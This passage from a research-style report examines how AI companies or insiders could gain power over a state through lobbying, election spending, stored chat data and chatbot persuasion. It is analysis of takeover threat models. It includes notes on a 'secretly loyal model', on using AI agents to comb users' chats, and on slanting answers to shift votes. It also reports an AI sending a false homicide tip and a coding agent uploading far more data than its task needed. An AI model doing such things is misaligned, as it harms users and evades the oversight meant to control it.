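| Amazon | about 18 (estimate) | about 9 (estimate) |
| Alphabet, including Google | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic | less than 3.5 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Anthropic's lobbying spending grew fastest. It was higher in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, a record for each company (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

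These amounts are trivial for the companies. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying cost about 13 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. Outsiders might also be able to pay for lobbying on OpenAI's scale, since renting 100 advanced chips for a year would cost most of what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. But outsiders would have trouble getting meetings with officials, many of whom already wanted to hear from the large AI companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia paid a combined 324 lobbyists, by Issue One's count.

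The companies lobbied on ordinary issues. Anthropic's third-quarter report lists export controls, children's online safety and a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests and protection from antitrust law for competitors that share safety information.

The reports leave out some of the ways companies and their leaders get access. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to President Trump's political committee, and Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for a new White House ballroom, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Zuckerberg sits on a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One also claims that the White House intervened to spare him and Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing in July 2026. If so, the favor was valuable, but the gifts may not have been the reason for it.

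### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI industry's election money in 2026. Leading the Future, which opposes most AI regulation, got its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and other investors. Public First supports stricter rules. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

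The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who ran for Congress in Manhattan. He was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to publish safety plans and disclose serious incidents. The figures below come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

| Spender | Side | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | more than 8 |
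| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | more than 13 |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | 3.3 |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and AI safety supporters | For Bores | 2.5 |
| Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor | For Micah Lasher | at least 10 |

The AI-related groups spent more than $27 million in total, though the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda put the figure above $29 million. The difference may come from how people count Public First's spending. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts it at $15 million. Using that figure and adding the $450,000 or more that AI companies' employees gave Bores directly brings the total to about $29 million.

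Lasher won the June primary with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its spending may not have been the reason. Its opponents spent more than twice as much, and Bores was the underdog from the start. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31% the day before the vote. The group's attacks may even have helped Bores by making him famous.

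People tied to OpenAI and people tied to Anthropic had funded opposite sides, so their money partly cancelled out. Neither side gained a dependable ally in Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised in his victory speech not to take direction from either company. Mukunda argued that the industry still benefited, because every politician now knew it would spend millions against a candidate it disliked, and fear of that might be enough to sway them.

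### The November 2026 midterms

The November results are a test of Mukunda's theory. Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without it. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

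AI super PACs lost their largest general election bet, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A group closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million defending Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help elect a governor who then endorsed state AI rules. Fear of this spending didn't seem to silence candidates either, as dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

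Elon Musk spent far more than either network, over $445 million. About $224 million of it went to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Musk has clear command of a frontier AI company and hundreds of millions of dollars to spend, yet he couldn't keep his allies in office in his own state. It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the losses don't show that his money had no effect.

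Even a personal donation can provoke opposition inside the company. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. This was legal, but after the Bores race so many OpenAI employees objected that he backed out of the second donation. OpenAI's employees had also got a decision at the top reversed in 2023.

### State AI laws and the White House accord

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies backed the ban, and Minkin (2025) found that the industry's biggest firms were spending record amounts on lobbying while Congress considered it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban, so the industry wasn't united, but the lopsided vote suggests that the lobbying had persuaded very few senators.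 An attempt to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill also failed that December.

The companies then did better with the president than they had with Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws, and the states kept theirs, though Issue One calls the order a moratorium on regulation. California had passed a law on safety plans and incident reports in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. The final version of the RAISE Act was weaker than the one the legislature had passed, and lobbying may have contributed to that. The maximum fine for a first violation, for example, fell from $10 million to $1 million.

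On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Each company agreed to:

- set up internal controls on how it develops its systems
- have its board supervise them
- bring in outside auditors

The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". That is close to what much of the industry had asked for. Trump already disliked regulation, so lobbying may not have influenced the outcome much.

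The government still had authority over the companies, though. In June, it had used export controls to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying in the first half of the year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), but this didn't prevent the halt. Weeks after the accord, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. According to VandeHei and Allen's *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026), the White House replied that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional".

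### What a government contract gives a supplier

Government contracts often bring an AI laboratory only a small amount of money. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, and even the full $200 million would be about 0.5% of a year's revenue at OpenAI's late 2026 pace. SpaceX earns much more from the government. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned it 28 launches worth $5.9 billion.

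A company also gains staff with security clearances through its government contracts. The government investigates these employees before they can work with classified information, a process that can take months. They learn how agencies operate and what officials need, and some may work on systems that most of the company's executives can't see. However, they have a legal duty to protect classified information, even from their employer, and could lose their clearances or go to prison for misusing it.

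A government can become dependent on a supplier if its own staff can't do or check the work. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Americans with clearances supervised them and entered their commands, but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Nobody showed that the engineers had done any damage, though the supervisors might not have recognized sabotage. Microsoft stopped the practice after the report.

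Cheap deals for civilian agencies could create dependence more gradually. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and Anthropic made a similar $1 offer for Claude. Google then charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini, and xAI charged $0.42 for 18 months of Grok. The companies were paying to get officials used to their products, and officials who had built routines around one assistant might not want to switch when the price went up. But the same agencies could try all four, which would make it easier to drop one. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026 showed that the government was willing to drop a supplier.

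Contracts also lead to regular meetings with officials and make a company look trustworthy to other customers. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, described the government as a "public validator" of new technology, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). An outsider group would find contracts much harder to obtain than campaign influence. Anyone with a few million dollars can fund a super PAC, but a company that wants to run AI on sensitive government systems usually needs security approvals and a record that officials can examine. The group could try to sell its model through an established contractor, but the contractor would want to know who was in the group.

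### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They joined a new unit called Detachment 201 to advise the Army on technology for about 120 hours a year.

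The appointments alarmed some people because they seemed to bring AI companies into the chain of command. The four men got a rank and access to senior officers but no troops. Reserve officers on duty must obey their superiors, so the Army gained more authority over Bosworth than he gained over the Army. The larger concern is that officers who advise on technology could favor their employers. The Army said the four men wouldn't work on matters that involved their own companies.

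### Access and authority

An executive with access can meet an official and perhaps change his mind, but the official has the authority to give orders with legal force. The companies have plenty of access and almost no authority over the state, so at each step they need the consent of someone who can refuse, change his mind later or lose an election.

Lobbying often works when a company asks for something that officials can defend in public, such as a contract or a delay in a new rule. An executive who wanted help to seize power would be asking officials to commit a crime and give up their positions. He would have to persuade many of them, and any one could report him. His competitors would also have a strong reason to expose him. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive had already paid for opposing campaigns over a disclosure law, and they would presumably care more about a rival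 taking over the country.

However, someone who wanted to take power gradually might never need to ask for anything openly illegitimate. Stopping a federal law is easier than passing one, because a bill must get through the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, and avoid a veto. An insider who didn't want the government to examine his internal models might therefore need it only to do nothing, and his lobbyists could argue for that in good faith. Likewise, an official who buys a secretly loyal model, as in Forethought's scenario, doesn't have to be corrupt.

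## Policies and court records: stored conversations as a source of leverage

A chatbot company may already have a record of what an official thinks, which a lobbyist would have to ask for. In March 2025, New Scientist used a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. Kyle had asked harmless questions about which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and OpenAI had them before any journalist did.

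### What a chatbot company holds

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists a user's name, date of birth, payment details, prompts, uploaded files and data from connected services among the data the company collects. Users who connect their phone contacts also give OpenAI information about people who have never used ChatGPT. Since April 2025, ChatGPT's memory feature has let it draw on a user's past conversations when it answers.

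Agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so they need access to much more data. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini can collect call and message logs, screen contents, information from connected apps and the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. If a user connects a mailbox, the company may be able to see emails from people who never agreed to deal with it.

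An agent can also take more than its task requires. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was uploading customers' entire code repositories. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk promised to delete everything, but customers had no clear way to check that he had.

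### Retention and staff access

The table compares published rules. The consumer rules come mainly from the companies' privacy pages, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The business rules come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's guide for administrators, OpenAI's app listing on Slack and the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

| Company | How long it keeps consumer chats | Business accounts | Who may read consumer chats |
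|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Administrators decide, with a 90-day minimum | Authorized staff and contractors, for set purposes |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 30 days for developers who connect through its API | Safety staff enforcing its rules, or others if the user agrees |
| Google | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Administrators decide, from 3 months to no limit | Reviewers, including contractors, who see a sample |
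| Meta | As long as Meta needs them, unless the user deletes them | Meta and the business can both see customers' chats | Reviewers, including contractors |
| xAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after a session | Authorized staff, for business purposes |

These are default periods, and all five companies allow themselves exceptions for legal or security reasons. Anthropic can keep a chat for two years if its automated systems flag it as a violation. Since last year, it can also keep chats for up to five years, without the user's name attached, if the user allows training on them (Anthropic, 2025). Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

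OpenAI allows staff to read consumer chats for four purposes: to investigate abuse or security incidents, to help users or fix faults, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. The wording for Grok has become looser. xAI (2025) told users that "a limited number" of authorized staff might read their conversations. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), issued under xAI's new name, omit those words and also give the company the right to use what people type "for any purpose". This doesn't prove that more people now read the chats.

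Many of the people who read users' chats are contractors. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's contractors told Business Insider they saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that this was more common on Meta's projects than on other companies'. One contractor, who reviewed thousands of chats a week, found personal information in more than half of them. Users had typed some of this information, and Meta had supplied some alongside the chats, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

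Business customers usually get stronger promises, but the company can revise them. Anthropic had agreed to keep none of some customers' data. In June 2026 it began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from most of these customers, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains. It did so because some attacks show up only across many requests. The safety measure is sensible, but customers who wanted these models had to let Anthropic store their prompts.

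### What people disclose

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used AI to classify about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, so that no researcher had to read them. Most were practical requests for advice, information or help with writing. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, or roughly 340 million of the 18 billion or so that users sent each week. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week.

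Anthropic's equivalent tool, Clio, uses Claude to summarize each conversation, groups similar summaries, and uses Claude again to describe each group. It leaves out groups so small that they could reveal an individual. In June 2025, Anthropic used Clio to sort 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9% were about emotional support, advice on personal problems or companionship.

Both companies designed these studies to protect privacy, but the protection comes from what they do with the results. The software still processes every conversation in the sample individually. Someone with access to the stored chats and a capable model could skip the grouping and have the model list the users who had mentioned an affair. Anthropic has already used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam, so it can choose to trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it.

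### The *New York Times* orders

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced the newspaper's articles. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts and most business use through the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements. For more than four months, OpenAI kept the chats that users covered by the order had deleted from their accounts.

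OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data.

In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers may use the conversations only for the lawsuit, so the order didn't make them public.

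The preservation order matters more than the sample for judging what an insider could do. It shows that OpenAI could stop deleting chats across most of its service within days. If the court had acted in secret, users would not have known. A chief executive who wanted to keep certain people's chats could tell his engineers that the lawyers needed them. Nobody is known to have done this, but engineers at a company facing many lawsuits would have little reason to doubt him.

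### Insider abuse at other companies

Employees of technology companies have misused this kind of access before. In 2015 Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, looked up the data of more than 6,000 users on behalf of Saudi Arabia, though his job of keeping the site running didn't require it. He flew to Saudi Arabia soon after Twitter confronted him. A colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, had accepted a luxury watch and $300,000, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The family of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker sentenced to 20 years for posts on an anonymous account, believes the spies exposed him.

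In 2014 BuzzFeed reported that Josh Mohrer, who ran Uber's New York office, had tracked a BuzzFeed reporter using God View, an internal tool that showed riders' locations. The same week it reported that Emil Michael, a senior vice president at Uber, had suggested at a dinner that the company spend $1 million investigating the private lives of journalists who criticized it. Uber said it had never carried out such investigations, and Michael apologized.

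Companies have also searched user data to find leakers. In 2022 ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok, admitted that employees had obtained journalists' location data to check whether the journalists had met its staff. It dismissed four people. Microsoft searched a blogger's Hotmail account in 2012 to identify who had leaked its software. Its lawyers approved the search, and its terms of service allowed it.

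These cases show that insiders abuse data for foreign governments, for their own company and out of curiosity. None of the cases gave anyone power over a state. Chatbot records could reveal more than location data, because people explain their plans and worries in them, but no comparable case involving an AI company is publicly known.

### Intelligence on officials and rivals

Officials have put sensitive material into chatbots. In January 2026 Politico reported that the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA had uploaded documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. A company insider who could read such uploads might learn of an investigation or a draft law early enough to prepare for it.

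AI companies can identify rivals among their users too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It said data about the requests had matched the public profiles of senior staff at one of them, Moonshot. Anthropic had good reason to carry out this security investigation. The same method would work on a legislator's staff, but any claim that someone has used it for politics is conjecture.

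### Blackmail

OpenAI's figures on suicidal users suggest that stored conversations contain material for blackmail, and criminals have used similar records. A hacker stole the notes of about 33,000 psychotherapy patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish company, and in 2020 he demanded money from the company and then from the patients. Few paid, tens of thousands reported him to the police, and a court sent him to prison in 2024.

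No AI executive is known to have blackmailed a user. One who tried would have to tell the victim that he had the information, and a victim who went to the police could expose the whole plan. He might therefore gain more by blackmailing a few well-chosen people than many, or by leaking a chat anonymously to ruin an opponent. The Vastaamo breach shows that outsiders can steal conversations too, but they would have to break in, and the company might fix the security flaw before they found what they wanted.

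### Predicting who would resist

Companies already draw conclusions about individual users from their behavior. OpenAI estimates users' ages, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose ads, as Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about politics, religion or health for this, which means that it must have some way to recognize them. (Knowing a user's opinions could also help a chatbot tailor its arguments to him.)

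Predicting who would oppose a power grab is conjecture, and would be hard across a whole population. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million users would organize serious resistance, and a classifier correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 organizers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be organizers.

A plotter could have a model read everything available about each member of a small group, such as the 535 members of the US Congress or the few thousand employees of an AI company. He would probably care most about colleagues who might report him. Employees often use the company's own AI for work, so he wouldn't need access to customers' chats to study them.

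### Limits on misuse

OpenAI says it logs all staff access to users' content. For the conversations it must keep from its most capable models, Anthropic promises a log that reviewers can't alter. Logs expose abuse only if somebody independent reads them. Uber introduced automated monitoring of staff access after the God View reports, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the company had stopped using the system within a year. Outsiders can rarely check whether anyone is reviewing the logs. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that Stanford researchers found a general lack of transparency in AI developers' privacy practices.

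Encryption is a stronger barrier because it doesn't depend on a colleague's honesty. A chatbot has to decrypt a question to answer it, but Meta's Incognito Chat does this in a sealed environment that Meta says its staff can't see into. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* describes this as an exception among major chatbots. But Meta writes the software, so users depend on outside experts to notice if it changes. Some of Anthropic's business customers can hold their own encryption keys and protect their stored chats by withdrawing the key.

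Privacy law deters open abuse better than secret abuse. Blackmail is a crime, the FTC can punish a company that breaks its privacy promises, and European regulators can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. But the US Stored Communications Act, which forbids unauthorized access to stored messages, exempts access that the service provider authorizes, and a chief executive might claim to have given that authorization.

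Fear of losing users is probably a weaker deterrent than it seems. Uber kept growing after 2014, and few people left Twitter because of the Saudi spies. A chatbot company might suffer more, since people can switch to a rival in minutes and business customers would worry about their own secrets. But the risk of losing users wouldn't deter someone who expected to control the government before the story came out.

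### Whether the rules bind executives

None of the five companies' published rules exempts senior executives. OpenAI's limits apply to all "authorized personnel", so a chief executive with no reason to read a chat shouldn't be able to open it, but he can influence who is authorized and what counts as a reason. Executives' own data may also get more protection than users' data. According to the FTC, for about six months Uber monitored access only to the accounts of a small group of prominent people, including its own executives.

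Twitter provides the best evidence of what happens when a chief executive demands full access. In December 2022, soon after buying the company, Musk told staff to give an outside journalist unlimited access to its systems. Security employees instead had colleagues look things up and pass on selected material. The FTC later concluded that obeying Musk would have violated an existing privacy order against the company. Musk needed those employees because he couldn't search the systems himself. An executive with an AI agent that had the necessary permissions wouldn't need to ask employees, who would find out only if they checked the logs.

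## Persuasion experiments: chatbots as a channel of political influence

An insider could learn from what people type into a chatbot, and could also change what it tells them. If millions of voters ask the same chatbot about politics, a slant in its answers might affect an election without any official's help.

### Users and political use

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. It was close to 1 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Its rivals mostly publish monthly figures, which also include people who open the product only once or twice a month. Alphabet counted more than 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app in early 2026. Meta AI reached 1 billion in May 2025, helped by its place inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Grok is much smaller. SpaceX reported that it had 117 million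 monthly users in March 2026.

These users are spread across many countries, and most of their questions aren't about politics, but many of them do ask about it occasionally. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed about 2,500 people and found that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. That was about a third of chatbot users. A single question about a party's tax policy would count, so the survey doesn't show how many users had long political conversations.

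### Chatbots before real elections

In late summer 2024, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each conversation had three rounds of messages and took about six minutes, and participants rated their support on a 100-point scale before and after. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by about 2–3 points. They put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

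Published accounts disagree about which side moved more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the reverse, with Harris voters moving almost four points toward Trump and Trump voters moving 2.3 points toward Harris. Participants' stated voting plans fit Bailey and Torres's version better. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, one in 21 people who hadn't planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking to the pro-Harris model, compared with one in 35 for the pro-Trump model. Either way, most people warmed slightly to the other candidate but still planned to vote as before.

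Lin and Rand's team found larger effects where opinions were probably less settled. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, a chatbot arguing for a less favored candidate moved people by about 10 points. The effect was also in double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted, so it is unclear whether the results would apply to a real campaign. This may have made them more guarded than ordinary users, but they had also agreed to hear the whole argument, which most voters wouldn't do.

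### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the subject. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for up to ten turns and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points further than the control group. Conversations with two versions of GPT, OpenAI's model family, were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect remained.

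Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several possible replies, for small and large open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
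| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The third method relied on a second model, which Hackenburg and colleagues trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

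Five outsiders could therefore build a very persuasive chatbot for little money, but they would still need people to talk to it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a separate American study, found that messages tailored with personal information were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A company's store of old conversations would therefore do little to make its chatbot more persuasive.

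The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the claims became less reliable as their number grew. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

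The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it didn't become significantly more persuasive. Rand's explanation for the false claims, quoted by Science News, is that a model that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones. The errors are a drawback for someone who wants to influence an election secretly, because journalists can check them.

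### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether professional campaigners are more persuasive than AI. Their four experiments for the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

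The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. No human persuader had an estimated effect as high as the AI's average.

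The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. This suggests the advantage might be smaller in speech, where the AI couldn't deliver its replies that quickly. Face-to-face persuasion and advice from friends might also work better than text from a stranger, but the experiments didn't test either.

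In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A plotter would therefore have to reach voters shortly before they voted or keep repeating the message. A chatbot that people use every week could repeat it, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

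Chatbots can also get people to act without changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage nearly 15,000 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. To count as having signed a petition, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two studies, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

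The methods that changed opinions most were not the most effective at getting people to sign petitions. A model told to focus on information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of any method. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Chatbots might therefore be useful to a political movement with many sympathizers and few activists, although signing a petition takes much less commitment than joining a protest or defying the police.

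In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics, which is a weakness because real users can close the window or change the subject. Participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two turns without losing their basic payment, yet they continued for seven on average, so they weren't simply enduring it, but they had still signed up for a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main difficulty in using AI to influence behavior. An AI company already has users, but most of them came for help with everyday tasks, such as writing an email or finding a recipe.

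### Slanted answers and writing help

A company could avoid this difficulty by slanting help people had already asked for. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side. The assistant affected both their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reviews research of this kind and concludes that writers are often unaware of the influence.

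AI writing assistance can also give readers a wrong impression of writers and their opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports on 2,939 people who wrote paragraphs about politics with and without help from leading AI models. The research team also used readers' ratings to train software that steers AI suggestions toward the writer's real opinion. A company that can do this could presumably also steer suggestions away from that opinion. If many people used the same assistant to write to their representatives, those representatives might misjudge what the public wanted.

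Answers to factual questions can also influence opinions. In a Yale experiment, ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events changed readers' social and political views, although nobody had told the chatbot to persuade them (Yale University, *AI's hidden bias*, 2026). The questions were neutral and the answers were accurate (Dolan, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, 2026). An accurate summary can still favor one side just by what it includes.

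Researchers at the University of Washington tested a cruder slant in an experiment with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. Some participants talked to versions of ChatGPT with hidden instructions, such as to respond as a radical left Democrat, and weren't told that the model might be biased. Their opinions moved in the direction of the model's bias, according to PsyPost's *A few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. However, the researchers chose obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm views. Opinions about a presidential candidate would probably be harder to move.

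These studies show that slanted help can influence people who haven't asked for a political argument, but they don't measure its effect on votes.

### How many votes could a slant change?

Suppose that 50 million American voters use one company's chatbot, that one in ten of them discusses politics with it, and that a slant in its answers changes the votes of two in every hundred who do. Then:

50,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 100,000 changed votes

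All three inputs are assumptions. Fifty million is about a third of the people who voted for president in 2024, and one in ten is a cautious figure compared with the British survey's. The last number is the most doubtful because it rests on counting a two-point shift in opinion as two people in a hundred changing their votes, but someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 22 will usually vote as before.

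The voting intentions in Lin and Rand's American experiment provide a rough check on the figure of 100,000 votes. If half of the 5 million people who discuss politics with the chatbot don't already support its candidate, changing the votes of one in 35 of them would yield about 71,000 votes, and one in 21 about 119,000. That makes 100,000 reasonable if a slanted answer works as well as an open attempt to persuade, which it may not.

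A voter who switches from one main candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. If all 100,000 switch, the margin changes by 200,000, or about 0.13% of the roughly 155 million votes in a presidential election. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Case | Voters using the chatbot | Share who discuss politics with it | Votes changed per 100 of them | Changed votes | Change in margin, percentage points |
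|---|---|---|---|---|---|
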